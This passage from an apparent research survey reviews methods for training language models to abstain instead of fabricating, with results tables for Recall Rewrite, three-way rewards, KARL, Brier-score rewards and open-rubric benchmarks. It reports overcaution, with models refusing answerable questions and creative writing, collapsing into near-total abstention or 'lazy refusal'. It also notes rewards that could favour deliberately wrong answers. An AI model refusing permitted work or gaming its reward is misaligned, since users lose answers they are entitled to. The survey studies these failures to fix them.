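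This method may reinforce fabrication, because the base model's own responses contain fabrications too. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the human responses. They split each response into single claims and used the model's own probabilities to score its uncertainty about each one. They then removed the most uncertain quarter and joined the rest into a new response. Llama-3.1-8B became more truthful after training on these responses, but a judge model rated its answers as less helpful.

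To avoid that loss, they also tried keeping every claim and adding a closing section that lists the uncertain ones. The trained model often listed the claims with high uncertainty scores, but its balanced accuracy at picking out the false ones was only 50% to 55%, where 50% is chance. Even the best cut-off on the uncertainty score would have reached only about 62%, so the labels used for training were themselves a poor guide to which claims were false.

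### Recall Rewrite

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) tests the model's memory of each claim more thoroughly. In its method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger "teacher" model splits each human response into claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on factual knowledge. The base model answers each question twice, and the teacher judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.

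A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Requiring two supporting answers prevents a claim from counting as known just because one question revealed its own answer. The teacher removes the unknown claims and rewrites what is left, or writes a refusal if too little remains. For the base model Qwen3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims in the training data counted as known.

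Becker and colleagues applied this method and several others to the same 3,468 training examples, then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The table's numbers for unsupported claims are calculated from the paper's other figures and rounded. Evidence Rewrite is a version of FLAME that removes any of the base model's claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Method | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Factuality score |
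|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Claim filtering | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

The factuality score overstates the improvement because it averages the percentage of supported claims over all 500 biography requests and counts each refusal as 100%. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Without the refusals, the average for Recall Rewrite is about 52 (76.4 × 500, minus 252 × 100, divided by the 248 biographies it wrote). The same calculation gives about 34 for ordinary SFT, so the biographies improved by about 19 points, compared with 42 when refusals are included.

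Even this comparison is uneven, since the people the model wrote about were presumably those it could describe most accurately. Becker and colleagues found that almost all of its refusals were for people about whom the ordinary SFT model had made false claims, but the ordinary model had also made true claims about some of them. Overall, Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 unsupported claims and 2,500 supported ones.

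Claim filtering removed fewer unsupported claims, about 2,900, but it removed only 18 supported ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with the value of a true one. FLAME didn't help here, despite its earlier success with Llama 2 70B. A 4-billion-parameter base model probably makes more errors in the responses it writes for its own training.

The effect was smaller on WildHalu, which covers 500 real-world subjects of many kinds. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2% and the number of refusals from 2 to 55.

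Recall Rewrite also increased over-refusal. Becker and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. Their precision and recall figures imply these rates of refusal on the answerable half:

| Type of unanswerable question in the set | Ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 12% | 27% |
| Real queries with nouns replaced by invented ones | 24% | 47% |

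Some of these refusals may have been appropriate, because a small model may not know the answer to a question that has one. Others clearly were not. In an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. On the rest, it did as well as the model trained with ordinary SFT.

### Varying only the known claims

The comparison of methods can't show that unknown claims cause fabrication, because the training sets differ in other ways, including the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore made three versions of the Recall Rewrite data, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed only in how many of the factual claims in the answers were known to the base model. The table shows the results on the 500 biographies.

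| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

All three models were trained on 302 examples of refusing, but only the one whose training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. This is close to a direct test of Schulman's claim, which would require training with the same examples of abstaining, with and without answers beyond the model's knowledge. The other two models probably refused less often because their training examples conflicted. If the training data pairs some unfamiliar subjects with refusals and others with detailed answers, the model can't rely on unfamiliarity to decide when to refuse.

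Becker and colleagues ran this test on only one model and one dataset, and it has other gaps. The average number of claims per answer fell from 16.5 in the first version to 12.6 in the last because unknown claims were rarer. Unknown claims also replaced known ones, whereas an ideal test would keep the known claims. The results for 50% and 0% are nearly the same, so the harm doesn't grow steadily with the share of unknown claims. Nearly all of the harm may occur well below 50%, which would matter in practice because unknown claims made up only about a fifth of the factual claims in the original data.

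### Changing the loss

Rewriting thousands of responses is expensive and discards information. Some researchers instead keep the original text and change how strongly training pushes the model to predict it. Under the ordinary next-word loss, the model can lower its loss on an unfamiliar name only by giving that name a higher probability.

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Seal, a method that gives the model a special token for rejecting a training target. When the next token of a training response doesn't fit the model's existing knowledge, the model can move probability to the rejection token instead. Another part of the loss discourages it from rejecting tokens it could have predicted. When the trained model writes an answer, the decoding procedure penalises continuations where the rejection token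 has a high probability. The paper reports that Seal reduced hallucinations on six sets of questions with short and long answers.

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, add a penalty for confidence in doubtful facts. A separate process marks the factual parts of each response and gives each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1. A sentence that relies on a riskier one takes on the higher score. The loss is then

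loss = next-word loss + λ × average over factual tokens of risk × −ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the target token. The second term is small for an unsure model and grows quickly with confidence. Before the risk is applied, it is 0.7 at a probability of 50% and 4.6 at 99%.

The penalty applies only if the target is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability is multiplied by (1 − risk). This keeps training from pushing the model towards another, unchecked answer. A token with a risk of 1 never receives the penalty, because its reduced probability would be zero.

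The average score on three factuality tests rose modestly, from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Xu and colleagues ran Seal's method on the same models, it helped only Qwen3-8B. The two question-answering tests supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checked responses against a supplied text, so they measure whether a model uses the information it is given more than whether it detects gaps in what it has learned. None of them measured abstention. PRISM's risk scores also reflect how well supported a sentence is, not whether the model has learned the fact, so a true and well-supported fact that the model never learned could get a low risk score.

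### Labels that go out of date

Most of these methods test the model once, before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, as Kaplan and colleagues found even with ordinary instruction data. Labels from before fine-tuning can therefore train the model to decline a question it has since become able to answer, or to answer one it no longer can. Cheng and colleagues' preference stage has this problem too, because it uses new responses from the fine-tuned model but labels from the original one. Methods that reward a model's current answers largely avoid this problem.

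Later stages of training can also change how often a model abstains. OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage, refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8% over the same stages. In Tülu 3, by contrast, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reduced abstention, and the correctness-only reward in the *KARL* experiments eliminated it. Becker and colleagues did not apply preference training or reinforcement learning to a Recall Rewrite model, so it isn't known whether the abstention it learned would last.

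## Teaching abstention with rewards

Schulman hoped that reinforcement learning would teach models when to use the expressions of uncertainty they had learned from examples, but the reward models of 2023 were poorly suited to this. According to The Decoder, Schulman noted that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers is better, but does not effectively signal how much better or more correct it is. Long answers are also difficult because they often mix true and false statements, just as a program may have one error in 100 lines.

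For short questions with known answers, developers can avoid the ranking problem by having a program or a second language model compare each response with the correct answer. They then need a reward that treats an abstention differently from a wrong answer.

### Three-way rewards

The simplest such reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used it with a version of GRPO that also divides by the spread of the rewards:

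advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The eight responses to the hard question in the earlier example include one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. Under the three-way reward, their average score is (1 − 4) ÷ 8 = −0.375, with a standard deviation of about 0.70. An abstention scores 0, which is above the average, so training now encourages it. The last column shows an easier question with five correct answers, one wrong one and two abstentions.

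| Response | Hard question, correctness-only reward | Hard question, three-way reward | Easier question, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | +1.98 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.90 | −2.12 |
| Abstention | −0.38 | +0.54 | −0.71 |

The same reward encourages abstaining on the hard question and discourages it on the easier one. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, so the sampled answers provide a rough test of whether the model is more than 50% likely to be right, without anyone having to label the questions in advance.

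Wei and colleagues trained two chat models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives average percentages when the models had no retrieved documents.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B right | Llama wrong | Llama declined | Qwen2.5-7B right | Qwen wrong | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
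| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by well over half in both models. Correct answers fell by about one percentage point for Llama and about four for Qwen, compared with more than 12 for each model after SFT with "I don't know" labels. When Llama was given retrieved documents, the reward lowered its wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

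Abstention also carried over to other tasks more appropriately than it did after SFT. On school mathematics problems, the Llama model trained with "I don't know" labels declined 91% of the questions, while the one trained with the three-way reward declined 3% and solved slightly more of them than the original model.

Wei and colleagues also tried adjusting the reward for abstaining to what the model knew. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question, and they gave a full point for abstaining if none of those answers was right. This slightly lowered the average score. They attribute the drop to labels that stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes.

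### Changing the reward for abstaining

Developers can easily adjust one number in a three-way reward, the reward r for abstaining. If a wrong answer scores −1, the confidence threshold for answering is (r + 1)/2. Wei and colleagues compared three values of r on CRAG, with retrieved documents. The "Right" column is calculated from their other figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
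|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score models by the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with 0, so the best reward depends on how the user values an abstention.

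Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested four values on medical entrance exam questions. They added "I Don't Know" to the four options and trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B. Before this training and without the added option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5% right, and both got the rest wrong.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite declined | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen declined |
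|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen abstained on 41% of the questions and cut its wrong answers by about two-thirds, but its share of correct answers also fell by 19.5 percentage points. Granite stopped answering altogether.

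Average accuracy may explain the difference. If Granite answers every question, it earns about −0.06 points per question (0.468 − 0.532), far less than the 0.3 it gets for always abstaining. Qwen earns 0.35 by answering every question, slightly more than it gets by always abstaining. But when the reward for abstaining was 0, Granite answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. Answering the same questions when the reward was 0.3 would have earned 0.43 points each, more than abstaining, so Granite seems to have abstained on questions it would have done better to answer. The test had only about 100 questions, so all these percentages are rough.

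### When a model almost never abstains

The method failed to teach abstention on open mathematics questions. The untrained Granite said "I Don't Know" in only 0.03% of cases when given the option. At that rate, only about one group of eight responses in 400 contains an abstention, so training can almost never compare one with a wrong answer. With an abstention reward of −0.25, the trained model never abstained. Its wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because it got better at mathematics.

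Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by using SFT to teach Granite to abstain before applying the reward. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers in the SFT data with "I Don't Know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, this model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. They consider this a success because the model gave half as many wrong answers as the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, adding SFT reduced wrong answers by only 8 percentage points, while correct answers fell by 31 points.

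A version that used "I Don't Know" only for questions the model had got wrong did even worse, answering 21.3% of questions correctly and 33.7% incorrectly at the same reward. Jha and colleagues suspect that this model abstained too often before reinforcement learning began, on about 60% of questions, and never recovered.

### Tying the reward to the chance of success

Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by making models abstain too often. In their *KARL* experiments, Gao and colleagues traced this to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. In such a group, abstentions get a positive advantage whenever they are rewarded more than wrong answers. These groups outnumbered the others that affect abstention, so training pushed the models to abstain before they had explored which questions they could answer. In one run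 with small batches, the three-way reward drove abstention to 100%. All the rewards in each group were then equal, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

*KARL*'s reward depends on whether the group contains a correct answer. If it does, a correct answer earns 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If it doesn't, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a correctness-only reward, which gives no signal when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. In the second, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

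The table compares the result with a fixed three-way reward, in percent of all questions.

| Model and test | Right, three-way | Wrong, three-way | Right, KARL | Wrong, KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 34.9 | 11.5 | 42.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 61.4 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedicine | 39.0 | 4.0 | 57.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 11.9 | 5.1 | 26.3 | 24.2 |
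| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 39.2 | 8.6 | 51.7 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedicine | 25.2 | 7.0 | 43.0 | 21.8 |

*KARL* gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, partly because its reward implies a lower threshold. In a group of eight responses where the other seven are all attempts to answer, abstaining earns more reward on average than answering only if the chance of being right is below about 20%. In larger groups the threshold is lower still. The lower threshold doesn't explain the whole difference, because *KARL* also did better on right answers minus wrong ones, the measure that the fixed reward trains a model to maximise, in five of the six comparisons (all except Qwen on Natural Questions).

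The two stages also need the right mixture of rewards. When Gao and colleagues used just the correctness-only reward in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage did not restore abstention. Llama ended up answering 55.5% of questions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed three-way reward and adjusts only the advantage of abstentions, adding 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. On the hard question above, one of five attempts was right, so the adjustment of 0.6 raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.54 to 1.14. On the easier question, five of six were right, and the advantage falls from −0.71 to −1.37. The adjustment therefore leaves the threshold at 50% but strengthens the incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it.

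Pan and colleagues apply it after GRPO has calculated the advantages. Changing the reward itself would raise the group average on hard questions, which would weaken the signal from the few correct answers. When they tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

The evidence for *TIAR* is weak. On AbstentionBench, it beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 question sets, and a method with no real advantage would do at least that well about a third of the time. The measure used for this comparison combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. Average accuracy was almost the same, 72.6% against 72.7%, and each result comes from a single training run.

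### Abstention in search agents

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that even a small fixed reward for abstaining can spoil the training of a search agent, which may search for evidence several times before it answers. They gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. A model following the threshold rule would abstain only if its chance of being right was below 5%, but an agent they trained from scratch abstained 99.9% of the time. With no reward for abstaining, the same kind of agent answered 49.3% of questions correctly. They attribute the collapse to "lazy refusal", since refusing is much easier than searching in several steps.

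Their remedy sets a separate abstention reward for each question. They first train an agent that never abstains and use it to estimate p, the chance of answering the question correctly. The base reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, answering pays better than abstaining once p is above 50%. When γ is 0.2, the threshold is about 25%. During training they also lower the reward if the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch, and raise it if the agent abstains less often.

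This improved modestly on a fixed reward when the agent had first been trained to search with SFT. The figures are averages over three question sets in which each question requires several facts.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 for every question | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adjusted for each question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

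The adjusted reward produced 4 percentage points more correct answers than the fixed one and about as many wrong answers. The agent got 66.2% of the questions it chose to answer right, compared with 55.9% when abstaining earned no reward. Its errors may come from failed searches as well as gaps in its knowledge, so these results apply only partly to capability misalignment.

### Why abstention can take over

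Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse the collapse mathematically. Suppose the model answers a question with probability h and otherwise abstains, and an internal number v controls h. Abstaining scores 0, and m is the average score for answering. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, where the number was v₀. The push that training gives to v is then

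push = h × (1 − h) × (m − β × (v − v₀))

where β is the weight of the penalty. When h is 50%, the factor h × (1 − h) is 0.25. When h is 0.1%, it is about 0.001. The factor multiplies both the signal from the rewards and the pull back towards the starting model. Once the model almost always abstains, it rarely tries an answer that could show it that answering pays. The penalty meant to keep it near its starting behaviour has almost no effect either.

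Collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average and the questions share a limited internal signal of confidence, so that losses on hard questions also make the model answer fewer easy ones. If each question had its own v, the model would end up close to the threshold rule. Collapse can look like progress on the reward curve, because the score of a model that starts at −0.5 points per question rises steadily to 0 as it stops answering.

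Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They limited the model's first token to two options, one that begins an answer and one that refuses. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% of these questions right. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000.

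Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the penalty developers chose for wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions and the eighth is a wrong answer scoring −L. The wrong answer is 7L/8 below the average, and the standard deviation is √7 × L/8, so its advantage is −√7, or −2.65, whatever L is. A lone correct answer gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the threshold moves to 50%. Developers who set L at 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% would train the model to answer questions it has only a 50–82% chance of getting right.

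Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* did not collapse because its penalty was already 1 and answering everything may not have lost points on its training data, especially with retrieved documents. This explanation fits the results without documents less well. A Qwen model trained with a correctness-only reward got 35.3% of CRAG questions right and 64.5% wrong, so answering everything would have lost points under the three-way reward. Yet the model trained with the three-way reward still answered about a third of the questions. Che and colleagues did not test ordinary responses, and their two-token setup may make collapse more likely.

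Their repair removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence, and developers withhold answers below a confidence threshold only when people use the model. Because the model always reports a confidence, training can always correct it. In the small model, the share of questions answered with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a probe of the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair works for confidence stated in words.

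### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward for confidence has to make honesty the best policy. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to judge forecasts, does this. If a model reports confidence q, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. With a true chance p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p.

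Used alone, this penalty would reward deliberate errors. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, has no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with a point for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. With honest confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its actual chance. If that chance is 30%, an honest report earns 0.09 on average and a claim of 90% confidence earns −0.27.

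The logarithmic score also makes q = p the best report, but its penalties have no upper limit, so it can favor deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts. With a point for correctness, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. With the Brier score, the expected reward is p², which hardly changes as p rises from near 0, so Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the confidence score.

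Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence between 0 and 1. They tested it on similar questions with all the evidence present, and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

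| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier confidence term to the reward reduced accuracy only slightly and nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions. The model trained only for correctness was 63% accurate with an ECE of 0.37, the same as if its confidence were always 100%. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the Brier term raised this to 0.69.

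Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. Earlier repairs to reward models also lowered stated confidence, but they relied on a reward model's judgement of quality, whereas this method checks each answer.

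Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tasks, with a large ECE of 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, and the Brier reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks. Adding a short SFT stage beforehand improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on the other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

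### Fixed thresholds and reported probabilities

A three-way reward trains a model to decide for the user whether to answer, while a Brier reward trains it to report its confidence so that the user can decide whether to accept the answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 90% confidence on 40 questions, 60% on 30 and 20% on another 30. The user, or a developer acting for the user, can use these confidence levels to choose which answers to accept.

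| Threshold | Answers accepted | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 50% | 70 | 54 | 16 |
| 80% | 40 | 36 | 4 |

A model trained to abstain below 50% can only produce the results in the middle row, and its answers need not show whether they have a 60% or a 90% chance of being right. Someone who loses four points by accepting a wrong answer and gains one by accepting a right one would score −10 with the middle row and 20 with the bottom row. Someone collecting ideas to check later might prefer the top row. One model that reports probabilities can serve both people, while fixed thresholds would require two models.

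Pan and colleagues describe an intermediate approach in which the user specifies a risk level t between 0 and 1, and training gives a reward of 2t − 1 for abstaining. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, this sets the confidence threshold for answering at exactly t. The model still decides whether to answer, but the user controls how cautious it is.

A model that reports probabilities still produces the false answer, and a low confidence helps only if the reader notices it or the developer hides the answer. The probabilities must also be accurate on the questions people actually ask. With an average error of 0.21, a cut-off at 80% could let through many answers with a much lower chance of being right. Abstaining at a fixed threshold requires less precision, because the model only has to separate answers above the threshold from those below it. But a model can also learn that boundary badly,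 as Granite did when it stopped answering.

Neither approach resolves Schulman's difficulty with long answers. Both reward a response as a whole, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that three outcomes are too coarse for long-form writing. A biography with 20 true claims and 10 false ones is neither entirely right nor entirely wrong, and a reader could not tell from a single confidence of 67% which claims to check.

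## Evaluations that state the cost of an error, and how current models score

Developers can train a model to abstain when it is unsure, but it will then score lower on most benchmarks, which count only correct answers. Benchmark designers could remove this disadvantage by subtracting points for wrong answers, but the right penalty depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

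The proposed solution is an open rubric, which states in the question itself how the grader will score errors and abstentions. For example, the prompt might say that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For an ordinary accuracy test, the prompt would say that only correct answers earn credit and tell the model to make its best guess. Testers can then ask the same question under several penalties and see whether the model adjusts. Students already adjust in this way when they guess on an exam but not in conversation, whereas accuracy benchmarks with no stated rule keep models "always in exam mode".

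### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with the SimpleQA questions and four models on their default settings. Each model answered first without the consistency method described earlier and then with it, which meant abstaining if two of its answers disagreed.

They told the models that abstaining would earn partial credit, then converted the scores to an equivalent scale on which abstaining earns 0 and wrong answers carry penalties. The table gives each model's average scores, first alone and then with the method.

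| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

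The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the method lowers in every model. But the method raises every model's score under either open rubric, so a developer would have reason to adopt it.

Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, since the method already scores higher when the grader subtracts a point but the prompt doesn't mention it. Stating the penalty mainly helps models that are working alone. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty, and the method raised it by about as much when the prompt did not.

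The small gains under the open rubric with no penalty come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. A developer who knew that a test measured accuracy could have done this without an open rubric. The rubric helps because one system can read the rule and choose the right procedure for each test, so the developer doesn't have to settle on a single level of caution.

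A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how often it guesses, as Claude Opus 4.5's results show. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, it answered 37% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, and abstained on 33% (calculated from its scores). When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose to 46%. If it then answered every question, it was right on about 27% of those it had previously declined (9 ÷ 33), so abstaining on them was sensible under a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

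At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when working alone, so they would have done better to decline every question. At a penalty of 3, it takes three right answers to offset each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only above a threshold of 75% accuracy. At a penalty of 9, the threshold was 90%. Every model fell below both thresholds on the questions it answered. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The consistency method improved their scores at both penalties.

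### Objections to open rubrics

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They argue for stating the rule because there is otherwise no agreed level of caution to measure. Without a stated rule, the test favours whichever model shares the designer's view of how bad an error is, and a model with good judgement can lose to an overconfident or overcautious one.

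Obeying a stated rule is also a different skill from judging the stakes unprompted. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt mentions points and still fabricate in conversation. Wording can strongly affect abstention, as when GPT-5-mini stopped declining SimpleQA questions once the prompt gave credit only for correct answers. A good score under open rubrics therefore shows that a model can act on its uncertainty when told to, but not that it will be careful when someone asks about the dose of a medicine. Kalai and colleagues agree that a test with unstated penalties suited to each context could measure this, but caution that comparing different harms is hard. Testers could also ask the same questions with and without the rule and compare the results to measure how much a model depends on being told.

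Another objection is that a scheme with three outcomes has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912". If the grader treats it as an answer, the model gets no credit for hedging, but if the grader treats it as an abstention, a model could hedge every answer and never lose a point. Kalai and colleagues describe the three-way scheme as deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle hedged answers.

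In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving "hallucination" for confident wrong answers and putting abstentions and hedged wrong answers in a separate category, expressed uncertainty. They found that only 35% of 91 papers on hallucination, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

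Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination and found that the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore look successful because it flags answers in which the model already admits doubt, while it misses confident errors that give the reader no warning.

They also rephrase each question to find out whether the model can answer it correctly under another wording. About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation, which is close to fabrication as defined here, and the methods they tested were much worse at correcting it. However, if a model never gives the right answer but admits uncertainty under even one wording, they label the question as expressed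 uncertainty, even when the model's reply to the original question was a confident falsehood. The label therefore doesn't reliably reflect what a user would have read.

Asking models for a numerical confidence would avoid having to classify hedges. Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and in mid-2025 most models had a calibration error above 70%. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right.

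### Who has adopted error penalties

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent benchmark with an error penalty. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so abstaining counts as 0 and the implied confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

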